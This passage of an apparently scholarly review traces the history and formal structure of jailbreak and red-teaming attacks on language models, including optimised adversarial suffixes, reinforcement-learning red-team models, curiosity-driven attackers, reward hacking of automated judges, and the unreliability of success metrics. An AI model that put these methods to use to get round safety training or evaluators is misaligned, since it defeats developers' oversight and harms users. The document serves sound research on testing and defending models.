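where y* is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request. The lower L(z) is, the more likely the model is to begin its answer that way. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would usually go on to comply.

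This attack is much closer to the attack on Atari agents by Huang and colleagues than to an adversarial policy. Both compute a loss from the victim's output and use white-box access to find input changes that move the loss in the desired direction. Neither trains an attacker. The search produces a fixed string, whereas an adversarial policy is a rule for responding to whatever the victim does. The main mathematical difference from images is that a pixel can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be replaced by another token, which makes the search harder.

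The formal comparison therefore divides jailbreak research into red-team models trained by reinforcement learning, which have the structure of adversarial policies, and optimised suffixes, which have the structure of image attacks. There is no sign in the mathematics that the work on adversarial policies influenced suffix attacks.

### The threat models side by side

| | Adversarial policy (Gleave and colleagues) | Red-team model (Perez and colleagues) | Optimised suffix (Zou and colleagues) |
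|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | An opponent's body in a shared world | The user's messages | A string after the user's request |
| Access | Black-box | Black-box | White-box for the search, black-box for transfer to commercial models |
| Limits on inputs | The simulator's physics | Well-formed natural language | Length only (20 tokens in the main tests) |
| Goal | Win the game | Find many varied harmful answers | Get the model to comply with a forbidden request |
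| Who judges success | The rules of the game | A trained classifier | An exact text match, or a judgement that may need a person |
| Zero-sum | Yes | No | No |
| Can the victim adapt? | Not during the attack | Not during the test, but its developer plans to repair it | Not in the open models, but companies update the commercial ones |

Whether an attack needs a limit on inputs depends on what counts as an error. Image attacks need one because the correct label depends on the picture. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has not fooled the model. A harmful answer, by contrast, is wrong whatever the prompt was. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes the threat model clearer than in other attacks on text, since the attacker may change the prompt in any way. Rando and colleagues stress that, without a limit, researchers lose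 a common standard for comparing attacks. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence could then count as an attack, though it reveals no new weakness.

Adversarial policies occupy a middle position, because the attacker's changes need not be small but the simulator's physics restricts every attacker equally. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a comparable restriction for text, which excludes prompts whose token sequences are too improbable under a simple statistical model of language. On every safety-tuned model tested, attacks adapted to this limit succeeded less often than unrestricted attacks given the same compute. Perez and colleagues insisted on natural language for a different reason, which was to find failures that ordinary users might encounter.

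In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues studied only such games because a victim's losses to an adversary have a clearer meaning there than in cooperative settings, a distinction that matters for chatbots. In a cooperative setting such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Anyone can stand in the road and hold up a car that always stops for pedestrians, but nobody would want it to drive on. In a zero-sum game, the victim's losses set a minimum for its exploitability, which measures how badly it does against its worst possible opponent. They can also show that the victim has not reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

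A conversation has no such benchmark. The chatbot receives no reward while it talks, and the people affected may include its developer, the user and third parties who never see the exchange. In red teaming, the developer employs the attacker. As with the robot attack, a failed search proves little. Perez and colleagues treated the absence of harmful answers as evidence of low risk only for the kinds of prompt they had tried.

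Whether the victim can adapt is less of a difference than it seems. In the worked example, a developer might retrain the victim so that A earns only 0.1 even after C. The attacker then has a new decision problem with a new T*, and its best plan is to play B twice for 0.51. Gleave and colleagues observed this pattern when they retrained a runner against its adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but new adversaries trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had. Commercial chatbots change more often and less openly. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their attack before publishing, and expected their examples to stop working. Rando and colleagues object that companies rarely report such changes, so outsiders can't tell which version a published result applies to.

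### Users and refusals

A runner gains nothing by cooperating with the blocker, but developers train chatbots to do what users ask, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Refusing every request would make a chatbot safe but also useless. Rando and colleagues note that any test of a defence must therefore measure whether the model remains helpful, which is harder than checking accuracy on a fixed set of images.

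This puts jailbreaks closer to the driving case that Gleave and colleagues set aside than to the games they studied. A model cannot be helpful without being somewhat open to exploitation. If it answers ordinary chemistry questions, it will sometimes help a person with bad intentions, and no rule determines how much of this is a fault. The objection applies less to extreme requests, which developers want their models to refuse no matter who is asking.

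Refusal also differs from the abilities that adversarial policies defeat, because it is a learned norm about when to use abilities. KataGo was trained to win at Go, and adversarial policies made it lose. A jailbreak gets around this norm but leaves the chatbot's abilities intact, so the chatbot may explain a forbidden subject very well, and a more capable model may do more damage when it fails.

Formally, this difference is smaller than it sounds. RLHF rewards a model for refusing certain requests, much as self-play rewards a robot for winning, so in both cases the attacker finds inputs on which the victim does badly at what it was trained to do. However, a company decides what its chatbot should refuse and can change its mind, whereas the rules of Go do not depend on KataGo's developers. Zou and colleagues expected that their list of forbidden requests might need revision for this reason.

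Rando and colleagues are not convinced that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images. The case for this view is that an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that people can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and that it is hard to define what the model must never produce.

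### Judging success

The rules of a game determine who wins. Even in the dispute over KataGo's losses by passing, the result was clear under any given set of rules. Language-model researchers could not take this way of measuring success from the work on games, so they had to build a judge to decide whether a jailbreak had succeeded.

*SelfDefend* (2024) writes the usual threat model with a function JUDGE, which takes a model's response and a harmful goal and returns "true" if the response meets the goal. Nobody has a reliable version of this function. The 2024 paper on improbable prompts observes that a perfect judge would be equivalent to solving jailbreaking. A developer with one could run it on every response and withhold the harmful ones.

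Zou and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their tests by supplying the exact harmful text the model had to produce. A program can check for an exact match, and the attack succeeded for 88% of the texts on the open model Vicuna-7B. But few attackers want one exact text, because most requests have many acceptable answers. In their other test, they counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, and accepted that a person might have to decide.

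Most researchers now use a program to decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under Zou and colleagues' suffix attack. One of them also labelled every answer by hand.

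| Who judged the answers | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 looks like the safer model when scored by the HarmBench classifier and the more vulnerable one when scored by OpenAI's tool, but human labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, and OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Some evaluators also apply different standards. One checks only whether the model refused, while others check whether the text could do harm, so an obvious joke in reply to a request for fake news can count as a successful or a failed jailbreak.

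The human labels come from a single annotator, so they are not definitive. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and according to all eight, a white-box method of disabling refusals succeeded far more often than the suffix attack. The choice of evaluator matters most when the difference between two attacks or two models is small. No evaluator gave a success rate near the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same Llama-2 model on new requests, so most of that gap probably comes from how each team ran the attack.

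Other work from 2026 suggests the same. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier detected 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models used as judges detected between 6% and 65%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that the ranking of seven models changed depending on how success was measured. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. The last two papers tested fairly small models.

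A judge's errors do more damage when the attacker optimises against it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this with 6,642 answers labelled by people. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automated judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another classifier had flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to the judges' overall performance.

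In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, looked like the strongest attack. It became the weakest once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged answers that were really harmful. This can happen because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. The researchers also tracked several attacks as they ran and found no consistent rise in human ratings of harmfulness.

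An attacker that exploits a faulty reward is doing what Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 as reward hacking. A robot adversary can exploit only the victim, because no judge scores its attacks, whereas a trained red-team model can be rewarded for exploiting either the victim or the judge. Perez and colleagues knew of this danger and recommended that developers with an unreliable classifier use it only to find candidates, then have people or other classifiers check them.

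Mohammedalamen and colleagues rejected language models as judges because of such findings. Instead, they scored each answer by how close its meaning was to that of a reference answer from a model without safety training. This introduced a different error, because some reference answers may themselves be refusals, which can inflate the success rate.

The difficulty is smaller in prompt injection, where the attacker often wants a specific action. Rando and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends an email without authorisation, and a program can check directly whether this happened.

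## What the first red-teaming and jailbreak papers cite

When Perez and colleagues trained a red-team model in early 2022, the procedure that Gleave and colleagues had used to train adversarial policies had been public for more than two years. The two training problems have the same form, so Perez and colleagues could have adopted the procedure, and if they had, a reader would expect them to cite it. Reference lists also show which earlier work researchers considered closest to their own.

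### Eight papers and their references

Eight papers from 2019 to 2023 cover the main early ways of attacking language models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of tokens that make a model fail when added to any text. Three of the papers date from 2022. One is by Perez and colleagues. In another, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid people to find errors in a filter for violent text and retrained it on them. In the third, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into harmful answers.

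The other four appeared in June and July 2023. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried existing automatic attacks on safety-trained models. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues trained an attacker without starting from a ready-made classifier of bad answers. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt asked why hand-written jailbreaks work. Zou and colleagues automated jailbreaks with optimised suffixes.

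| Paper | References covered | Attacks on reinforcement learning agents | Main ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, 2019 | All 37 | None | Image attacks; an earlier token search called HotFlip |
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | All (about 90) | One paper on agents' weaknesses, as an example of methods that use weights and activations | Image and text attacks; human adversaries in dialogue |
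| Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | All 55 | None | Adversarial training on images; essays on AI alignment; human adversaries |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Related-work section | None | Crowdworkers who attacked dialogue systems |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | All | None | Adversarial machine learning |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | All 65 | None | Token searches; earlier prompt generators trained by reinforcement learning |
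| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | All 58 | None | Users' jailbreaks |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Related-work section | None | Image attacks; token searches; users' jailbreaks |

For the papers by Ganguli and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues, the table covers only the passages that relate their work to earlier research. An author would normally acknowledge an important influence there, but either paper could still contain a passing reference elsewhere.

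The one partial exception is a 2020 paper by Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal on finding and visualising weaknesses of reinforcement learning agents. Perez and colleagues cite it, alongside a study of individual neurons in an image model, as an example of what can be done with white-box access, one of the advantages that a developer's own testers have over outside attackers. They had not used white-box methods themselves and recommended them for future work. The citation therefore shows that they knew of at least one paper on the faults of agents, but it has no connection with the design of their red-team model, which needed only black-box access.

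Perez and colleagues do not cite Gleave and colleagues. The omission is somewhat significant because their reference list is long and reaches well beyond red teaming, into data privacy, social bias and the copying of training data. They also suggested training the red-team model and its target together, so that each would keep improving against the other, and compared this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data while another learns to tell it from real data. Someone who had adversarial policies in mind might instead have compared it with self-play, or with the experiment in which Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, whose Go and chess programs had learned by self-play, so they probably knew of a comparison from reinforcement learning that they could have used.

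### From image attacks to optimised suffixes

The papers on searching for strings of tokens describe their origins most clearly. Tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly, so HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if one token replaced another. The estimate is rough, but it avoids testing every possible replacement.

Wallace and colleagues built on HotFlip and combined it with another idea from image research. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had described universal perturbations, single changes that can be added to many different images. Wallace and colleagues wanted the same for text. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input, y the output that the attacker wants, and t the string to be added. They looked for the t that minimises

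E[L(y, f(t, x))],

where L is the loss and the average runs over many inputs x. Averaging over inputs is what makes the string universal. Once someone has found it, other people can use it without access to the model or any knowledge of machine learning.

Wallace and colleagues tested their attack first on models that judge whether a film review is positive, and then on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow from the first, adding a single word to it could cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%. They searched for these words using two models, but the words reduced the accuracy of a third model slightly more. Many of the effective words were already associated with a particular answer in the training data. "Nobody", for example, was strongly associated with contradictions, and the models had learned the association instead of the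 logic. Wallace and colleagues saw attacks as a way to reveal such shortcuts as well as to expose security holes.

They then ran the search on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 117 million parameters. They sampled 100 continuations of the resulting string, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same string produced such statements 58% of the time in a version about three times as large. This covers most of what Zou and colleagues reported four years later, since they also used white-box access to find a universal string that transfers to another language model and makes it produce offensive text. GPT-2, however, had no safety training to overcome.

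In 2020, Shin and colleagues, who included two of the researchers behind the universal triggers, introduced AutoPrompt. It used a similar search to find prompts that elicit knowledge from a language model, rather than to attack it. In early 2023, Jones and colleagues used a related search, ARCA, to audit language models for unwanted behaviour. Zou and colleagues describe their own method as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the string before comparing replacements, while their method compares replacements across the whole string. With the same number of model evaluations per step, this change raised the rate at which Vicuna-7B produced the exact harmful text from 25% to 88%. Two other existing optimisers never made it produce that text.

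Zou and colleagues name the algorithm they started from, explain the one change they made, and measure how much it helped. None of these papers shows similarly direct influence from the work on agents.

Zou and colleagues also explain why nobody had automated jailbreaks in this way before. They describe adversarial attacks as "a largely separate line of work" from the training that companies used to make chatbots refuse harmful requests. Earlier attempts to combine the two had mostly failed, and they attribute this to discrete tokens, which limit what an attacker can change and make the search hard. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that existing methods could not reliably attack safety-trained models through text. They left open whether the techniques of adversarial machine learning would work on such models at all. Their attacks did succeed against models that accept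 images as well as text, where the attacker could alter pixels. That result supports Zou and colleagues' explanation, because safety training failed once the input was continuous. Carlini and Nasr then co-wrote the paper with Zou and colleagues, which largely answered the open question.

Discrete tokens can explain only part of the delay, since the 2019 search had already worked on GPT-2 despite them. Another reason is probably that the public had no widely used safety-trained chatbot to attack until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The suffix attack followed eight months later. Zou and colleagues say that every element of their attack had existed before in a similar form, and that combining them carefully made the difference.

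Research on agents offered another way around the obstacle, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs no gradient from its victim, and the method is the same whether the victim reads pixels or tokens. Zou and colleagues kept using gradients and improved the search. They introduce adversarial attacks as a topic that arises most often in computer vision, with some applications to other kinds of data, including text, and do not mention agents.

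### Human attackers and users' jailbreaks

Red teaming grew out of different work, in which people carried out the attacks. In the 2019 paper *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan and colleagues had people write messages to fool an offensive-speech classifier, then retrained it on the messages that succeeded. In 2021, Xu and colleagues extended the approach to whole conversations by having crowdworkers try to make chatbots say offensive things. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains about 5,000 conversations.

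Perez and colleagues trained their offensiveness classifier on this dataset, so it also determined the reward for their red-team model. They used the dataset's 2,598 opening questions as a human baseline. They also turned 20 of its offensive questions into templates to test for bias against particular groups, and gave the red-team model some dialogues from the dataset as examples when testing longer conversations. This reuse is strong evidence of direct influence.

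They automated the testing both because human testers are expensive and because people overlook things. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply in their tests, 37 did not occur in the human dataset. They presented the red-team model as a complement to human testers and did not compare it to opponents in games.

Ganguli and colleagues used human attackers and collected 38,961 attacks. They name the work of Xu and colleagues, and a similar effort by another team, as closest to their own. Crowdworkers talked with a chatbot for a few turns, and at each turn they chose the more harmful of two possible answers. Offering two answers doubled the chance of finding a fault, and the workers' choices provided data to train a model to rank answers by harm. The attacks were less varied in origin than their number suggests, since about 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them.

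Ganguli and colleagues drew partly on expertise from outside machine learning when they designed the project. They were worried about how the task would affect the workers, so they interviewed specialists in trust and safety, the part of an internet company that deals with abuse. They followed the specialists' advice on warnings and let workers avoid topics that might distress them.

Both teams distinguished their work from automatically generated adversarial examples. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that such examples often look arbitrary or unintelligible to people, and so belong to a different kind of attack. Perez and colleagues criticized earlier attacks on text, including the universal triggers, for nearly the same reason, and asked for well-formed questions that an ordinary user might type. They would probably have found a robot that wins by lying on the ground similarly odd. Researchers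 interested in how people misuse chatbots might therefore have passed over adversarial policies even if they knew about them.

Early jailbreak research took its examples from users. Casper and colleagues cite a GitHub page where a programmer had collected jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues studied hand-written jailbreaks and attributed them to faults in training. In their account, training to be helpful can conflict with training to refuse, and safety training may not cover everything a model has learned to do.

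Zou and colleagues took a specific idea from users. Their algorithm minimises a quantity chosen to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request, and they say that people who write jailbreaks by hand had already given this approach some attention. They also credit Wei and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues. None of the eight papers attributes anything as specific to research on agents.

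### Ziegler and colleagues as a possible bridge

Research on adversarial policies might have influenced jailbreak research through AI alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. People in that field had reason to follow research on both agents and language models. Of the eight papers, the one by Ziegler and colleagues is the most likely to connect the two. All but one of its authors belonged to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they worked on nearly the same problem that Uesato and colleagues had studied in 2018 with a racing car and a humanoid. In both cases, a system performs well almost all the time, but its rare failures are unacceptable and random testing seldom finds them.

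Ziegler and colleagues call this high-stakes reliability. They assume that there is an ordinary measure of the system's performance and a type of failure that must not happen even once in use. They also assume that people can recognise such a failure in any training example they see, but that checking every output after release would cost too much.

The test case was a deliberately simple task in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth where nobody may come to harm. A second model, the classifier, scores each candidate sentence and rejects those that seem to contain an injury. An injury that the classifier lets through counts as a catastrophe, so attacks on the system targeted the classifier.

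Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries by hand, looking for ones the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words the classifier was most sensitive to and suggested replacements that would lower its score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far, keeping the number of examples constant so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

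| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find an error by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed and did not measurably worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary text. The estimate for manual attacks is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the final classifier. As the classifier became harder to fool, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a sentence that only implies that a character has died, though the researchers could still construct clearer failures. Their method made the classifier more robust against attacks like those in its training, but not as reliable as they had intended.

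The project's references connect it firmly to alignment theory. Its sources for adversarial training are the 2014 paper on images by Goodfellow and colleagues and two online essays by alignment researchers, one by Paul Christiano on worst-case guarantees (2019) and one by Evan Hubinger (2021). Christiano also proposed the project. None of the 55 references concerns an attack on a reinforcement learning agent. They include systems that learned to play games only as examples of recent progress, and other reinforcement learning work because it concerns learning from human preferences. Any evidence that attacks on agents shaped Christiano's or Hubinger's thinking would have to come from their own writing or recollections.

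Ziegler and colleagues name the 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues on offensive speech as the work closest to their own. Ziegler's team also tried to train a language model as the attacker, without success. They recommend that others try reinforcement learning for this, citing a paper by Perez and colleagues that was then three months old, but not the three-year-old work on adversarial policies.

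More surprisingly, Ziegler and colleagues do not mention the method that Uesato and colleagues used to estimate how often agents fail when failures are rare. At the end of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues observe that random testing is a very inefficient way to measure a reliable classifier. In a test of about 100,000 examples, their best and worst classifiers differed by a single error. They suggest a statistical method that Webb and colleagues published in 2018 for estimating rare failures of neural networks. The method of Uesato and colleagues works when early and late versions of a system fail in related ways. The project seems to have been a good place to try it, because Ziegler and colleagues had a series of four classifiers and found that examples which fooled the last one worked nearly as well on the others.

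Ziegler and colleagues knew Uesato and thank him for reading a draft. They don't cite his work on agents, though they cite his paper from the same year on the danger of testing image classifiers with weak attacks. He may not have mentioned the work on agents, or they may have thought it too remote to include. The acknowledgement shows that an idea could easily have passed from one field to the other, but nothing in the paper shows that one did. On this evidence, alignment theory influenced them, but any influence from attacks on agents is conjecture.

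### How much the missing references count

Stephen Casper had worked on adversarial policies before he and his colleagues wrote their red-teaming paper. The paper does not cite that work either, so a missing citation in the table does not always mean that a paper's authors were unaware of adversarial policies.

Casper and colleagues also had the most natural occasion to cite the work on adversarial policies. They used PPO to train a language model to write prompts, calculating its reward from the target's answers and leaving the target unchanged. Gleave and colleagues had used the same algorithm for their simulated robots. Casper and colleagues say they chose reinforcement learning because earlier papers had used it, it requires only black-box access, and a trained attacker can produce new prompts with little computation. All three reasons would apply equally to adversarial policies, but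 the earlier papers they name are about prompts for language models.

One of their experiments ran into a problem familiar from reinforcement learning. They rewarded the attacker for drawing false statements out of GPT-3, using a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims to identify them. The classifier labelled 95% of the resulting answers as false, but the answers showed no particular tendency to be untrue, and many were violent or abusive fragments that made no factual claim. The attack worked better when the researchers had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements and allowed "neither" as a label. They describe the first classifier as a "hackable" source of reward, using the vocabulary of Amodei and colleagues, but cite no research on agents that exploit a reward. The term was already common in machine learning by then, and researchers often use common ideas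 without citing a source.

References that do appear can also be misleading, in ways that a program counting citations would miss. Casper and colleagues first published their paper in June 2023, but the October version cites work that Zou and colleagues released in July, so that reference cannot reflect an influence on the original experiments. Casper and colleagues also several times cite the wrong 2022 paper by Ethan Perez, evidently meaning the one on red teaming, and they list the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues among methods based on a different mathematical technique.

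The reference lists are not independent of one another. Ethan Perez led the first red-teaming paper, co-wrote the one by Ganguli and colleagues, advised Casper and colleagues on their approach, and commented on a draft by Ziegler and colleagues. If he thought of red teaming as a development of dialogue safety, others may have adopted that view from him. The 2019 paper on triggers adds little evidence, because it came out in the same year as the paper on adversarial policies and its authors had hardly any time to notice the latter.

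This can greatly affect the strength of the evidence. Six of the eight papers have complete reference lists that include no adversarial policy or attack on an agent's observations. The table below shows how far a 50% initial belief that this group of papers drew on attacks on agents would fall, first if all six lists count as independent evidence and then if only three do. The lower count treats the three papers connected through Perez as one and leaves out the 2019 paper. The first row assumes, as in the earlier invented example, that influenced authors omit the reference 40% of the time and uninfluenced authors 95% of the time. The second row raises the figure for influenced authors to 80%, since Casper's case suggests that even people who know the work well may leave it out.

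| How often influenced authors omit the reference | Six independent lists | Three independent lists |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 80% | 26% | 37% |

The invented rates matter more than the number of papers, and nobody has measured the real rates. The papers' actual references are firmer evidence. They show how a token search led to the suffix attack and how a dataset of human attacks was used in the first red-team model, with no research on agents in either history.

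## Where trained attackers of language models came from

Of the early attacks on language models, the red-team model of Perez and colleagues is the most similar to an adversarial policy, because they trained it by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim. Their training procedure offers evidence about whether they drew on research on adversarial policies, which their reference list does not settle. Several parts of the procedure could easily have been different, and they credit a source for each of the main ones.

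### A red-team model in four stages

The victim was a chatbot that DeepMind made from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, by adding a written introduction before every conversation. The red-team model also started as Gopher, and Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions with it.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first gave Gopher a one-line instruction to list questions and collected 500,000 different ones without any training. A classifier rated 3.7% of a chatbot's answers as offensive, and 18,444 questions had drawn such answers. Adding five of the earlier questions to the instruction as examples, favouring ones that had worked, raised the rate to 7.7%. Fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions produced a rate of 8.7%.

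Reinforcement learning came last, starting from the fine-tuned model (a warm start) and using the actor-critic algorithm A2C. The actor writes a question one token at a time, and at each token the critic estimates the reward the finished question will receive. Training makes the actor's choices more likely if the reward is higher than the estimate and less likely if it is lower. A text without a question mark received a fixed penalty.

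The warm start gave the attacker some successes to learn from, as weak early versions of KataGo had done for Wang and colleagues' adversary. Gopher could already write fluent questions, and about one in 27 of them worked, so Perez and colleagues could train the attacker on its successes against the finished chatbot without needing weaker victims.

The remaining part is the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which discourages the red-team model from repeating one successful question. The team minimised

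α · (divergence from the starting model) + (1 − α) · (A2C loss),

where α is a number between 0 and 1.

A simplified version of the problem shows how sensitive the result is to this penalty. Let σ₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes question x, R(x) the average reward for that question, and β the strength of the penalty. The policy with the best balance between average reward and β times the divergence is

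σ(x) ∝ σ₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β).

Suppose the starting model writes two questions equally often, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 that the answer to the first is offensive and 0.99 that the answer to the second is. With the team's reward, −log(1 − r), the ideal policy writes the second question 50 times as often as the first if the penalty weight β is 1, and 2,500 times as often if β is 0.5. Halving the penalty can thus move the policy from strongly preferring one question to repeating it almost exclusively.

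### The sources of the procedure

For A2C, Perez and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues on general methods for deep reinforcement learning. For the penalty, they cite four papers. Three are about generating text or other sequences, including two led by Natasha Jaques, on fine-tuning sequence generators (2017) and on learning human preferences in dialogue (2019). The fourth, *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2018), comes from research on agents in general.

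The fourth is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), led by Daniel Ziegler, who later worked on the injury classifier at Redwood Research. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, supervised the red-teaming project at DeepMind, so the method can be traced to that project through a person as well as a citation.

The setup resembles RLHF, which commonly uses the same kind of penalty. The main difference is that Perez and colleagues rewarded the model for drawing offensive answers from another model rather than for pleasing people. A team that already knew how to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning could train an attacker by changing only the reward.

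Language research had its own precedents for attacking dialogue models. Haochen Liu and colleagues published *Say What I Want: Towards the Dark Side of Neural Dialogue Models* in 2019, the same year as the paper on adversarial policies, and *Chat as Expected: Learning to Manipulate Black-Box Neural Dialogue Models* in 2020. Judging by the second title, researchers were already studying how to learn attacks on a dialogue model from the outside. Perez and colleagues cite both papers among methods for getting offensive text out of language models. They also cite Bartolo and colleagues, who trained a generator of test questions in 2021 on about 50,000 handwritten examples, whereas Perez and colleagues aimed to do without such examples.

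These sources can explain the procedure without any contribution from Gleave and colleagues, although someone could have heard about adversarial policies and then built an attacker from familiar methods. Language-model fine-tuning can also explain why the attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, which a shared origin in image attacks cannot.

### Success at the expense of variety

Perez and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning with three strengths of penalty. They compared the results with those from their other methods and the human baseline, using equal-sized samples of questions. The last column below gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in each question overlap with those in the others. A higher score means the questions are more alike.

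| Source of the questions | Offensive answers | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no training | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Gopher with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned Gopher | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
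| Human attackers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate of offensive answers, but the red-team model's questions became much more alike. In the run with the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". When asked what it would do if nobody could see it, the chatbot often talked about spying on people. Human attackers had apparently overlooked this fault, but thousands of examples of it gave the developers little more information than one.

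The 42.3% figure probably overstates the attacker's success somewhat, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result. With the strongest penalty, the trained model was about as successful as the human attackers, and its questions were similarly varied. It also relied much less on offensive questions.

Prompting alone could also reach that level. Perez and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher that they never trained to attack. When they filled its prompt almost entirely with questions that had already worked, 13.4% of the answers to its questions were offensive. Its questions were more varied than the trained model's, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, but more than a third of them were themselves offensive. Training mainly added the very high success rates, which came with more repetitive questions.

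### Borrowing from research on exploration

Two years later, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, gave two reasons why trained red-team models repeat themselves. First, a standard result about Markov decision processes is that if the victim and the reward stay fixed, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness, so training tends to drift towards one. Second, the usual objective does not reward new prompts, so a red-team model could keep some randomness and still keep choosing among a few prompts it had already used.

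A stronger penalty restores variety, but it also pulls the attacker back towards a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Hong and colleagues therefore added two kinds of reward. With x for the prompt, y for the target's answer, R(y) for its harm score and σ(x) for the probability that the red-team model writes x, they maximised the average of

R(y) − β · (divergence from the starting model) − λ log σ(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

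The term −λ log σ(x) is an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness because it is larger for prompts to which the model assigns low probability. B₁ and B₂ reward novelty by comparing x with every prompt the model has generated during training. B₁ falls if x shares many word sequences with them, and B₂ falls if x is close to them in meaning.

With the novelty rewards, a prompt's reward depends on what the red-team model has written before and declines with repetition, so no single prompt can remain the best choice. This decision problem differs from the one-player problem of 2019, in which the attacker's reward for a given outcome never changed.

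Hong and colleagues say they "borrow ideas from the curiosity-driven exploration" literature in reinforcement learning, and they cite papers going back to 2007. Researchers developed those methods for agents that must explore environments where rewards are rare. An agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the bonus shrinks as the situations become familiar. Hong and colleagues also observe that entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning for robots and video games, but rare in prominent work on training language models with it.

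In the first test, the attacker, a copy of the small language model GPT-2, added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and another copy of GPT-2 continued the text. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as attackers trained without the new rewards, and its prompts were more varied. Against instruction-following models such as Dolly-7B, it produced more successful prompts and more varied ones, perhaps because exploring helped it find better attacks. It also drew toxic answers from a version of LLaMA2 that had been extensively tuned on human preferences.

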